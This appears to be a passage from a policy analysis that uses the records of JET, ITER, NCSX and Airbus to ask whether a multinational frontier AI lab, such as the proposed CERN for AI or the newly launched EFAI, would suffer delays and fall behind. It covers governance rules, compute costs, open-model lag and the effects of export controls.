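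No single country could block a decision by JET's council once the project was under way. Decisions needed 26 weighted votes, and large members such as France and Germany had five each. Sheffield, who was presenting JET to American officials as a model for future collaborations, advised them to avoid vetoes and unanimity wherever possible and to delegate authority over all aspects of the work. ITER's Council still needs unanimity for its most important decisions.

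JET's site dispute supports his advice. Before June 1978 the project needed agreement among ministers, and it lost more than two years. Afterwards it had majority voting and a strong director, and it lost almost no time. The same countries took part in both periods, so the number of members cannot explain the difference. But the task also changed, from choosing a site, which always produces one winner and several losers, to building to an agreed design.

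A second comparison within JET is between the parts it ordered itself and the heating systems, which national laboratories developed. The parts JET ordered arrived on time, according to *Assembly, Commissioning and First Operation of JET* (1984). Sheffield listed JET's lack of control over the development of the heating systems among the project's bad features. The schedule of experiments depended on these systems, and it began to slip within a year of first plasma. This fits the view that dividing responsibility causes delay, but Gibson wrote that the particle beams pushed available technology to its limit, so they might have been late under any management.

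JET was a much smaller machine than ITER, with a vacuum vessel of about 108 tonnes compared with 5,200 for ITER's, but it was a larger step beyond earlier machines. *Mission and Highlights of the JET Joint Undertaking* (Jacquinot, Keilhacker and Rebut, 2008) reports that JET's plasma volume and heating power were about 100 times the standard of the time. JET's design dimensions imply a plasma of roughly 150 cubic metres, so ITER's 800 is only about five times larger. JET was easier to build because its technology was familiar and its size manageable, even though its designers were extrapolating much further in physics than ITER's.

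JET also had a political advantage that ITER could not copy. Its members already belonged to Euratom or had agreements with it, so they could use an existing treaty, budget and legal form. They still had some trouble working together. JET had to recruit through the national laboratories and had filled only 222 of its 275 approved posts by the end of 1979. British and Euratom employees worked under different terms of employment, which complicated recruitment and pay.

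### Small numbers and missing machines

Four machines are too few to separate the effect of governance from that of their other differences. Wendelstein 7-X holds about 30 cubic metres of plasma, and NIF has no ring of plasma. The EU's share of ITER's construction cost alone is several times the cost of any of the four, and very large projects may run late whoever owns them. ITER also faces nuclear licensing. Wendelstein 7-X and JT-60SA do not use tritium, and JET started with ordinary hydrogen and used tritium only later.

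The division between joint and national machines is imprecise, because Wendelstein 7-X received European money and NIF answered to two authorities within one department.

A list of finished machines also leaves out those that governments abandoned. One of these was the National Compact Stellarator Experiment (NCSX), a purely American project at Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory in New Jersey. In 2002 planners expected it to cost about $75 million and start in 2007, but the official baseline later became $102 million, with a start in July 2009. The physicist Stewart Prager said in Physics Today's *US stellarator aborted* (2008) that its magnets looked "like they were hit by a truck". Princeton University's *PPPL to phase out compact stellarator experiment, upgrade spherical torus program* (2008) says planners underestimated the cost because the assembly was complex.

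By February 2008 the estimated cost of the US National Compact Stellarator Experiment was $152 million, and the machine was 55% complete, according to *Decision on U.S. Stellarator Nears* (2008). The last proposal put the cost at $170 million and completion in August 2013, according to Physics and Physicists' *US National Compact Stellarator Experiment Cancelled* (2008). The Department of Energy cancelled the project in May 2008, after spending about $92 million.

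If the department had accepted that proposal and the laboratory had kept to it, NCSX would have had a slip ratio of

(2013 − 2002) / (2007 − 2002) = 2.2

NCSX fared worse than Wendelstein 7-X, which had similar difficulties and cost growth but survived. Leaving NCSX out therefore makes national projects seem to finish on time more often than they do. Cancelling it may still have been sensible, and a single government can cancel a project much more easily than ITER's members can.

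Joint projects can also disappear from the list, but they are more likely to do so before construction begins. If ministers had failed to agree on Culham as the site in 1977, JET would have had no slip ratio, and the list would lack its best example of an international machine built on schedule.

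## Proposals for a multinational AI lab, and joint AI projects so far

No multinational lab has yet built a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models of its time. The nearest attempt is EFAI, a non-profit laboratory that seven European countries launched on 2 December 2026 and that is due to start work in 2027. Researchers have been proposing larger labs since 2023. Some of their designs have a strong director and few vetoes, which makes them more like JET than ITER. Others follow the example of the aircraft maker Airbus, because it began as a European consortium and eventually outsold Boeing.

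### Four designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most radical design, a single lab with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes a European institution named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a commercial company that would join up existing national labs and AI firms. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with AI talent and computers but not enough of either to stay at the frontier alone. Unlike MAGIC, these last three labs would compete with American and Chinese companies.

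| | MAGIC | CERN for AI | Airbus for AI | Blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | All countries, perhaps led by the US and China | EU and EEA countries, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | Mid-sized powers in Europe and Asia, and Canada | Bridge powers |
| Who pays | Members; no budget given | The EU, governments and companies: €30–35 billion over three years | Governments and private partners; no total given | Members, in money and in kind; no total given |
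| Who decides | No voting rules given | Members vote on strategy, a director decides the rest | Managers, on commercial grounds | Appointed leaders, overseen by members |
| Where the compute sits | One isolated site | One to five sites | National computing centers | A few core sites, plus shared national capacity |
| Aims at the frontier? | Yes, after proving its models safe | Yes | Yes, but starts with existing open models | Yes, or close to it |

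MAGIC depends on a global ban on training runs above a set amount of computation. Member governments would make cloud companies block these runs and would restrict exports of AI chips. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations. GPT-4 was already on sale, and OpenAI had used about ten times that many operations (10²⁵) to train it, according to Juijn, Pataki and colleagues in *CERN for AI*. The limit would also have to keep falling, because the computation needed to reach a given level of performance drops about tenfold every two years, according to estimates cited by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*.

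A monopoly lab could work slowly without falling behind, as long as everyone obeyed the ban. MAGIC's researchers would first try to build provably safe models as capable as existing ones, and would stop if they failed. But Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately don't address the hardest part of the plan, persuading governments to accept such a ban.

They also cite ITER as a machine too costly and complex for any single nation to replicate. That comparison is weaker now that China is designing a larger reactor of its own.

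Ho and colleagues also name ITER, along with CERN, as a model for an international AI Safety Project, which would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. The project would study the risks of models that others had built, so it would not have to compete with AI companies. But it would depend on those companies for access, and Ho and colleagues worry that it might draw safety researchers away from the labs where they are most useful.

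### How the competing labs would be run

Petropoulos and colleagues give the most detailed account of governance. Each member country would have one representative on a board, with votes weighted partly by how much the country invests. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, and the European Commission might have a tie-breaking vote. The board would appoint the executive director, who could hire and dismiss the other directors and would have full control of daily work. ITER's rules, by contrast, require unanimity to choose the director-general and the management structure.

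Their preferred legal form is a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU can set up for research with governments and companies. Its main attraction is speed. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that buys Europe's public supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed. But it had hired only 36 people by the end of 2023, well short of its target, and an AI lab would have to compete for much scarcer staff. JET was also a Joint Undertaking, and so is Fusion for Energy, the EU's agency for ITER. Their very different records suggest that the legal form matters less than an organisation's rules and managers.

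About €25 billion of the €30–35 billion budget would go to data centers. The budget comes from Juijn and colleagues' earlier report, which recommends a single site for researchers. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that AI chips last about four years on average, so members would have to start replacing their largest investment soon after the first three-year budget ended. The research programs would last five to seven years, so they would also outlast that budget.

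Tan and colleagues would start much smaller. They suggest that ten people could use existing open models to build a first product in three months, with about $150,000 of computing. The company would begin with a few national labs, and governments could support it by buying its services, taking shares or lending it public computers. Tan and colleagues advise against permanent national quotas for contributions, and want a plan for closing the company if it fails.

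They attribute ITER's delays to fluctuating political and financial commitments. That explanation fits the American spending limits but leaves out the defective parts and the slow decisions about design changes.

Abecassis and colleagues keep ITER's contributions in kind, so members could supply computers, data or researchers instead of cash. Their plan is less specific about how decisions would be made, but it calls for managers who can act without a long wait for consensus.

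Their cost projections show how much such a partnership would have to raise. They start with $480 million for the most expensive training run of 2025, that of xAI's Grok 4, and assume that the cost grows 2.4-fold each year. For 2028 this gives

$480 million × 2.4³ ≈ $6.6 billion

The computers would cost more. A leading cluster cost about $3 billion in 2025, and if that cost grows 1.9 times a year, one in 2028 would cost about $20.6 billion. Companies build several clusters and train many models, so neither sum is an annual budget. The estimates are very uncertain. The same method gives $1.15 billion for a leading training run in 2026, while Anthropic's chief executive had predicted $5–10 billion.

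Abecassis and colleagues make a weaker case on talent. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The figure includes people who were born in Canada or France and now work in California. It shows how many people a new lab might try to attract home, but is little evidence of how many would come.

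### EFAI, the first of these labs to get money

The French presidency announced EFAI as a public-private venture in Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), and governments will contribute time on public computers.

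That is about one thirtieth of the proposed CERN for AI budget. The private money comes to €160 million a year, a third of the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

The computing time is more substantial. The automated news service behind Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) gives a figure of 100 million GPU-hours a year (a GPU is the type of chip that trains most AI models). A year has 8,760 hours, so this equals

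100,000,000 / 8,760 ≈ 11,400 GPUs

running without a break. Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000. EFAI would therefore have roughly half of one large European machine, while leading companies train on clusters of more than 100,000 chips.

EFAI's founders seem to accept that they cannot win on scale. Telecompaper describes EFAI as a lab for frontier models, but Le Fil IA reports that it will study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world. A small lab could make an important discovery this way, but it would then need far more computing power to turn it into a frontier model, and a company with more chips might do so first.

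Other recent agreements provide for cooperation on AI without creating a joint lab. In July 2026, 29 countries including Russia and Brazil signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China promotes as a forum for cooperation and governance (AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden are setting up an AI defense center to share good practice (The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense*, 2026). The day after EFAI's launch, the French and Dutch leaders announced that eight large European companies would work together on AI projects (Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*).

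### The record of earlier joint projects

| Project | Partners | Money | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | More than 1,000 researchers, using a French public supercomputer | Computing time worth about €3 million | Began in 2021, released in July 2022 |
| OpenEuroLLM | 20 European universities, companies and computing centers | €37.4 million, plus computing time | 2025 to 2028 |
| Trillion Parameter Consortium | Supercomputing centers and research labs worldwide | Members fund their own work | Began in 2023 |
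| EU AI gigafactories | The EU, governments and companies | More than €20 billion in EU commitments | Expected in 2027 |

BigScience is the best example of a joint project that finished a large model. The American-French company Hugging Face organized it as a research workshop that was meant to last a year. The researchers trained their model, BLOOM, in just under four months on 384 GPUs and released it 14 months after the workshop began. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-3. It worked in 46 human languages, and anyone could download it.

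BLOOM was behind the frontier. Its own developers found that it performed about as well in English as the original GPT-3, which OpenAI had released two years earlier, and worse than newer models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. This comparison is a little unfair, because BigScience aimed mainly for openness and a wide range of languages. The project had no treaty or council of governments. Its success shows that a large international group can train a model quickly when one organization coordinates the work and one computing center supplies the machine. EFAI expects to have almost 100 times as much GPU time every year as BLOOM used in total.

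OpenEuroLLM has a more formal structure and an official budget of €37.4 million. Its partners are developing open models for all the official languages of the EU, and planned to release the first versions by mid-2026 and the final ones in 2028. The budget excludes most of the computing, which public supercomputers provide, but it is still small for 20 organizations to share. Tan and colleagues doubt that such consortiums can produce a competitive product, because each partner brings its own research agenda. They would prefer a company with one product plan. However, OpenEuroLLM was designed to support languages that commercial developers neglect, and it could succeed at that without approaching the frontier.

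The Trillion Parameter Consortium is a looser arrangement whose members exchange methods and data for building very large scientific models but don't share a lab or a budget. It therefore provides little evidence about whether governments could run a lab together.

The gigafactories would address Europe's shortage of computers. In 2024 the EU's eight shared supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips between them, many of them old, while Microsoft alone was aiming for 1.8 million by the end of the year, according to Juijn and colleagues. In November 2025 Abecassis and colleagues expected five gigafactories to have at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. When they wrote, the formal competition to choose the sites had already slipped from late 2025 into 2026.

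Half a million chips would be about 16 times as many as the shared supercomputers had in 2024. But a gigafactory is a data center that many users can rent, and the owners would have to agree before a single lab could use all five. The chips would also come mostly from American companies, which would give the United States some control over a project meant to reduce dependence on it.

### How Airbus caught up with Boeing

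Airbus is a more encouraging precedent because it succeeded commercially against much stronger rivals. In the late 1960s American manufacturers dominated the airliner market, and Europe's national firms were each too small to compete. France and West Germany agreed in 1969 to build a wide-body aircraft, the A300, and founded Airbus Industrie the next year. Spain soon joined. Britain's government had withdrawn because it doubted the aircraft would sell, but the British firm Hawker Siddeley continued to make the wings.

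Airbus's partners divided the aircraft by country. France took the cockpit and final assembly, Germany most of the fuselage, Britain the wings and Spain parts of the tail. This resembles ITER's division of work, with two important differences. Each country made the same large parts from one model to the next, so its factories improved with practice. Airbus also had a single sales organization that heard directly from airlines. Early in the design, engineers cut the A300 from 300 seats to about 250, which suited airlines better and allowed the plane to use an existing engine.

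Even so, Airbus took decades to overtake Boeing. The A300 entered service in 1974, but for more than a year in the mid-1970s Airbus sold almost none. Airbus broke through in America in 1978, when Eastern Air Lines ordered 23 after trying four almost free. The smaller A320 followed in 1988 and became a bestseller. Airbus first won more orders than Boeing in 1999 and first delivered more aircraft in 2003, 33 years after its founding.

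Governments made this patience possible by lending Airbus much of the development money, which it had to repay only if the aircraft sold. The World Trade Organization later ruled that some of these loans were unlawful subsidies.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that AI differs from the aircraft business of the 1960s. There were few airlines, and governments owned many of them and could influence what they bought. AI companies serve hundreds of millions of people directly, so governments would find it harder to guarantee a market. New aircraft also took many years to develop, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. Newcomers to AI do have one advantage, because they can start with a powerful model that someone else has released, whereas nobody could copy a Boeing 707.

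Airbus is also a selective precedent, because it was a joint project that succeeded. Britain and France built the supersonic Concorde in the same period, with similar firms and generous public money, but only their own national airlines ever bought it. Tan and colleagues mention more recent disappointments, including Gaia-X, a European cloud-computing project that suffered from infighting.

### Why Airbus became one company

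For its first 30 years, Airbus was a partnership of national manufacturers that owned their factories separately. Each partner was both an owner of Airbus and a supplier, which negotiated a price for its parts and kept its real costs private. A partner could therefore profit from expensive parts even when the consortium needed cheaper aircraft, and Airbus's central managers could not easily move work to the most efficient plant.

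The French, German and Spanish manufacturers merged to form EADS in 2000. The next year EADS and Britain's BAE Systems put their Airbus factories into a single company, with EADS owning 80%. The partners replaced the old consortium structure because it made costs hard to control, even though the consortium had already caught up with Boeing in orders by then.

National divisions persisted after the merger and soon caused problems with the A380. Airbus launched the double-decker aircraft in December 2000 and promised the first delivery in 2006. Each A380 contains about 530 kilometres of wiring. Engineers in Hamburg designed the cable bundles for the fuselage sections made there, but they used an older version of the design software than their colleagues in Toulouse, where workers assembled the aircraft. The two versions did not exchange data properly, so changes at one site did not always reach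 the other. When the sections arrived in Toulouse, some of the cables were too short to connect, and workers had to pull out and refit wiring by hand.

Airbus delivered the first A380 in October 2007 and only 12 more in 2008. EADS expected the delays to reduce its profits by €4.8 billion. The slip ratio for the first delivery is

(2007 − 2000) / (2006 − 2000) ≈ 1.2

which is low by the standards of fusion but flattering, because most customers waited much longer than the first one.

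Single ownership helped Airbus respond. The head of Airbus and one of the two chief executives of EADS resigned within three weeks after a major delay was announced in June 2006. ITER, by contrast, took 17 months after its 2013 assessment to appoint a new director-general. But EADS had two chief executives because France and Germany each wanted one, and it kept that arrangement until 2007.

Boeing had similar trouble without any governments as partners. It let suppliers in Japan, Italy and the United States design and build large sections of its 787 airliner for its own workers to join together. Many sections arrived incomplete or did not fit. Boeing launched the aircraft in 2004, promised it for 2008 and delivered it in 2011, a slip ratio of about 1.8. The A380 and the 787 both suggest that splitting closely connected work between distant sites can cause long delays even under one owner.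 The single research site that Juijn and colleagues propose would avoid much of this risk. The company that Tan and colleagues propose would be more exposed, because different countries might train, adapt and test the same model.

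## Would a multinational AI lab fall behind as ITER did?

A multinational AI lab could avoid most of what delayed ITER, but any remaining delay would hurt it more. ITER has lost many years, but no other tokamak has yet reached ITER's goals. An AI lab that lost two years could find that its planned model was worse than one anyone could download.

Fusion and AI are very different, but ITER's record can still be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and concludes that a precedent can warn policymakers even when the technologies have little in common. Finding that a lesson does not carry over is also informative.

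### Which of ITER's problems would return

Members of an AI lab could still contribute in kind, but computing time would cause less trouble than reactor parts because it has a market price. Each ITER member has to work out what its parts cost, and Physics Today reported that US Department of Energy estimates for the US share ranged from $3.9 billion to $6.5 billion. Data centers also don't have to fit together to within millimetres, as the sectors of a vacuum vessel do.

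However, members might offer old computers, or machines that other researchers also need. Large training runs work best on many similar chips in one place, and Abecassis and colleagues accept that concentrated computing will keep a slight advantage. The lab could take cash for its main cluster, as JET did for its machine, and use donated computers for smaller experiments. Cash would also give one team control of the budget.

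Governments would probably still want a national share of the work. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes EU countries competing over who will host the computers, whose company will lead and who will get the jobs. In *The Moonshot* (2026), a detailed plan for a joint frontier lab, Leicht expects some finance ministries to insist on local data centers and also proposes spreading the lab's staff across several cities to help with recruitment. Spreading the data centers should do less harm than spreading the staff, because the parts of a frontier model project depend on each other at least as much as those of the A380's wiring, which distant teams got wrong. Members could compete to host data centers while the researchers stayed together.

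Slow joint decisions are the problem most likely to return. Brookings proposes that a supermajority approve large allocations, so that no single member could block them, and that professionals make the technical decisions. This would help, but ITER's Council could also have voted on many disputed matters and rarely did. Better rules also do not create trust. Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats* reports that a review after ITER's 2015 reforms praised the new management but found that trust between the central organization and the domestic agencies was "still not deep". A stronger safeguard would be to let the director's proposals take effect unless members voted them down by a fixed date.

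Giving one country the final say might speed up decisions, but the lab could still run late. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a lab led by the United States, which would consult its allies and then decide. One of Belfield's models is the Joint Strike Fighter, an American-led program in which partners' rights depend partly on how much they pay. Belfield acknowledges that the program is notorious for running late and over budget.

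ITER also suffered because its members signed manufacturing contracts before the design was finished. AI researchers can change their software in days, so an AI lab would face this problem mainly with chips, buildings and power supplies. It could order chips in batches and review its research plan every few months, though long official roadmaps would make that harder. Noetra, a Japanese consortium backed by 44 companies and organizations, has scheduled one model for around fiscal year 2028 and another, for robots, for around 2030. Those dates may suit industrial robots, but a frontier lab could not sensibly specify a model four years ahead.

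Nuclear licensing has no close equivalent in AI today. Data centers need building permits and grid connections, but governments can speed these up when they consider a project urgent. Leicht points out that Germany built liquefied gas terminals within ten months after its 2022 supply crisis. Governments may later license the models themselves. Belfield outlines how they could move from requiring notice of large training runs to approving each one in advance, based partly on nuclear safety cases. If they do, a joint lab should have one regulator whose decisions all its members accept. Licensing would slow the lab but not necessarily make it fall behind, because rival companies would face similar rules in the same countries.

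Untried hardware would probably delay a multinational AI lab much less than it delayed ITER. The lab could buy chips that companies already use in large numbers, whereas ITER's manufacturers had to learn to make the vessel and magnets. This is a major advantage, because novel parts badly delayed earlier fusion machines. The lab would lose that advantage if members also used it to build up their own chip industries. Brookings recommends supporting Japanese and Korean chipmakers, which may be good policy, but a frontier lab should not have to wait for their products.

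### What would be harder than at ITER

Computers lose value while a consortium argues. If the $20.6 billion cluster that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028 loses its value evenly over a chip's typical life of four years, each idle day costs

$20.6 billion / (4 × 365) ≈ $14 million

and a six-month dispute would waste about $2.6 billion. A magnet coil can wait in storage for years at much lower cost, although ITER's members did have to keep paying their staff.

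The lab would also have to pay its researchers far more than governments normally do. Leicht budgets $40 billion over four years for about 3,000 technical staff, or $3.3 million per person per year, because a public project could not offer shares that might rise in value. Another $10 billion would compensate recruits for shares they gave up by leaving their employers. The $10 billion Leicht allows for 150 senior researchers looks too high, since the stated pay of $5–8 million a year comes to at most $4.8 billion over four years. Correcting this would hardly change the $65 billion total for staff. JET's difficulties with two pay scales suggest that such large differences in pay would cause resentment.

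Secrecy would be a bigger problem for a multinational AI lab than it is for ITER, which shares its knowledge with all its members. Several of them now use that knowledge in their own programs. A frontier AI lab relies on trade secrets and has to stop rivals from stealing its models. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, an essay proposing a "CERN for AI", Brundage suggests dividing the most valuable methods among separate groups so that no single leaker could reveal them all. He concedes that this could damage the lab's culture and make the lab harder for outsiders to trust. Dividing the methods would also frustrate governments that had paid for access. More members would mean more people with access to secrets, and even the wartime atomic bomb project at Los Alamos failed to keep Soviet spies out.

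Export controls could stop the lab altogether, because it would depend on American chips. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. The US government could restrict chips in a similar way. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold the European machines and materials that American chip companies need. Brookings advises against such threats because they would invite the confrontation that members want to avoid.

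Washington might also object to the lab itself. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to other countries, which said that joining Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The letter may never have been sent, but Japan, South Korea and the EU have signed Pax Silica. ITER has been much better protected from politics, as Russia's continued participation shows.

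Finally, a newcomer would lack the AI agents that now do much of the work at leading companies, including writing and running code. According to Leicht, Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing competing ones. Leicht proposes setting aside $3 billion to buy access to foreign agents for the first 18 months. AI companies can use their best models to design the next ones, an advantage ITER's rivals would not get from a finished fusion reactor.

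### What would be easier

An AI lab could rent computers while it waited for its own. Anthropic, a leading AI company, pays $1.25 billion a month to use a cluster owned by its competitor xAI. Leicht proposes spending about $25 billion on renting chips and taking over public supercomputers, so that researchers could start work at once. ITER's scientists have to wait because no one else has a tokamak of that size.

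AI methods also spread quickly, since researchers publish some of their work and take the rest with them when they change jobs. Leicht regards hiring from leading companies as a largely legal form of industrial espionage. But new hires may be bringing less knowledge with them, because companies increasingly keep their teams apart and AI agents reduce the need for people to share information.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, would help most. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that this model from the Chinese company Moonshot scored 55 on a widely used index in October, when the best closed model scored 58. Moonshot released the weights in November. A consortium could adapt a model like this instead of spending its first years reproducing others' work. Fusion companies can use ITER's published designs, but they still have to build their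 own machines.

The lab could not count on such releases continuing. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to oppose the release of models that might help people make weapons. They also note that some licenses forbid military use.

### What a two-year delay would cost

A slip ratio measures lateness against a project's own promise, but an AI lab also has to consider how far competitors advance while it waits. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, offers a way to measure this. For each open model, Raschka finds the first date on which a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score on the same index. On 3 December 2026 the results were:

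| Model | Score | Time since a closed model reached that score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, best closed model | 368 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, best open model | 337 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, best American open model | 323 | 177 days |

Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the model had not changed.

Suppose a multinational lab had planned to release a model as good as Kimi on 3 December 2026, but its computers arrived two years late. If it then trained the model exactly as planned, the model would be

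93 + 730 = 823 days

behind, or about 27 months instead of three. In points, the best closed score rose by 45 in the 177 days before 3 December. At that rate it would rise by another 186 in two years, and the lab's model would trail by 217 points instead of 31. The second calculation is less reliable, because it extends half a year's progress over two years.

The lab could limit the damage by discarding its old plan. If open models were still three months behind in late 2028, it could download the best one and spend six months adapting it. Assuming this work made the model more useful to members but no more capable in general, the lag would be

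lag of the starting model + time spent adapting it = 3 + 6 = 9 months

The procurement delay would not add to this lag, although members would have gone without their own model for two and a half years. A consortium should therefore choose its model as late as possible. ITER's members had to settle their design early, because manufacturers could not start on the large parts without one.

These estimates depend on how the gap is measured. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 tests, finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably more reliable, because developers can't train their models on the questions. Companies may also have better models that they haven't released. But even if the gap started at ten months, a two-year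 delay would account for most of the final 34 months.

A delay of this length is realistic. The European Commission announced its plan for AI gigafactories in February 2025 and opened the tender on 30 July 2026, more than 17 months later. Brookings expects the first gigafactory to open around mid-2028, whereas Abecassis and colleagues had expected five by 2027. Even if they meant the end of that year, the slip ratio is about 1.2, which would be excellent for a fusion project. But the first gigafactory would still open almost three and a half years after the announcement, which is nearly as long as a chip lasts. The public money on offer has also fallen, from an intended €20 billion to at most €10 billion.

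ITER's D-T operation has slipped by 12 years since the 2010 baseline, yet no tokamak has beaten the Q that JET reached in 1997. In AI, the closed models that first reached Ergo's and Kimi's scores came out only 84 days apart. At that pace, the field would make almost nine such advances in two years. An AI lab could therefore have a lower slip ratio than ITER and still fall much further behind its field.

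### Whether a joint lab could catch up

The partnership that Abecassis and colleagues propose would start at a disadvantage. By their figures, the United States had about 1.08 million leading AI chips or their equivalent in October 2025, while the other G7 countries together had 79,000. They argue that DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came fairly close to the frontier with much less money than their American competitors, and that a joint lab could bet on new methods instead of matching the leaders' spending.

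Leicht doubts both arguments. The low published costs of some Chinese models cover only the final training run, not the experiments that led to it. New methods might work, but a company with more chips would probably find them first. Leicht would therefore copy the leading companies, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years, roughly 400 times EFAI's initial funding. More than half of the money would pay for three million advanced chips and the data centers to house them. Another $80 billion would go to political protection, such as electricity subsidies and payments to regions that host data centers. Leicht admits to not being a chip expert and claims only that the figures are of the right order of magnitude.

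Leicht thinks the lab might produce a frontier model with that money within two years of launch. Like ITER's early dates, this forecast allows for few unforeseen problems. If the lab slipped by the same ratio as ITER's D-T operation, 1.6, two years would become more than three. At the ratio for ITER's start of research, 2.8, they would become 5.6, and the money would run out before then. Leicht intends the plan partly to show what success would require and does not expect governments to pay for it.

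Brookings draws the more modest conclusion that middle powers should share only what requires scale, such as large training runs and computers, and concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and ports. Buyers in these fields care about who controls a system as well as how capable it is, so a lag of several months would matter less. Governments could also guarantee customers, because EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. But the plan would still cost several hundred billion dollars by Brookings' estimate, while existing European and national programs could provide only tens of billions. Members might also remain dependent on American or Chinese companies for the underlying models.

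Brundage would avoid the race by bringing the leading companies and their governments into one project. They would first secure their chips and data centers, then work together on safety, and only then jointly build much more capable systems. A project far ahead of everyone else could stop to fix safety problems without losing its lead. Brundage accepts that the joint project might become an ineffective bureaucracy, and that a member with a secret AI program could use its votes to slow the joint one. The suggested remedies include choosing some decision-makers at random and planning in advance how to close the project if it fails.

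These remedies address how the project would run, but getting companies and rival governments to join is harder. Compared with a private or a purely national project, Belfield ranks the American-led version first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and preventing misuse, but last for feasibility, without which the other advantages would matter little. These rankings are one researcher's judgments.

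### Whether it would need to keep up

Whether a close second place is worth having depends on what members want from the lab. Leicht argues that it would rarely be worth the cost. If the United States restricts access to its best models, a follower can no longer study or imitate them and will fall too far behind to be useful. If access stays open, members can buy American models. Abecassis and colleagues also warn against following at a distance, but they say a partnership "need not dominate the frontier" to give its members more bargaining power. They add that even a failed partnership would leave members with trained people and useful infrastructure.

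Leicht's argument is too simple, because access could also be unreliable without ending permanently. The suspension in June 2026 was temporary, and a country with its own model a few months behind the frontier could have kept essential services running until access returned. This is a reason to maintain a backup, but an adapted open model might provide one for a small fraction of $500 billion.

A lab devoted to safety research would need to study frontier models but not necessarily build them. Brundage notes that outside researchers who examine the inner workings of models usually have to use open ones that are somewhat behind. If the gap were three or four months, much of that research would still be relevant. But some dangerous behavior may appear first in the newest models, so the lab would need agreements with companies to test those, on site or through secure connections, more than it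 would need a large cluster of its own.

Some safety advocates consider a multinational AI lab a distraction from treaties and inspections. They argue that governments would most likely fund a lab that tries to catch up, which would add a competitor and do little for safety. Merging the leading companies and pausing development might help, but they consider this unrealistic. They would prefer governments to agree on limits first and then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear sites. They assume that safety depends more on enforcement than on further research.

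That is a strong objection to a catch-up lab that governments promote as a safety measure, but a weaker one to a lab meant to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. According to the literature that Hatz reviewed, inspections are also difficult because software is harder to monitor than uranium and governments disagree about AI's risks. Inspectors could still manage if they concentrated on chips, according to one of the reviewed studies. A joint lab might train some of those inspectors, but a testing institute could do that at much lower cost.

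An agreed slowdown would make a lag less damaging. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that American law require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. If every advance took 84 days plus such a wait, a two-year delay would leave a joint lab four or five advances behind instead of almost nine. That lab would still be badly out of date, but one only three months behind might stay within one advance of the leaders.

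If the joint lab were outside the United States and exempt from the same rule, it could use each waiting period to catch up, and American companies would have good reason to demand an end to the rule. A slowdown would therefore have to cover the joint lab too. Amodei opposes a general pause, and the proposal does not require companies to develop models together.

Britain's plans also allow for cooperation without a joint lab. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Governments could start on all of these without first building a frontier model. If they later agreed on a slowdown strict enough to remove the pressure to compete,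 joint development would become more practical, because members could take time over decisions without falling further behind.
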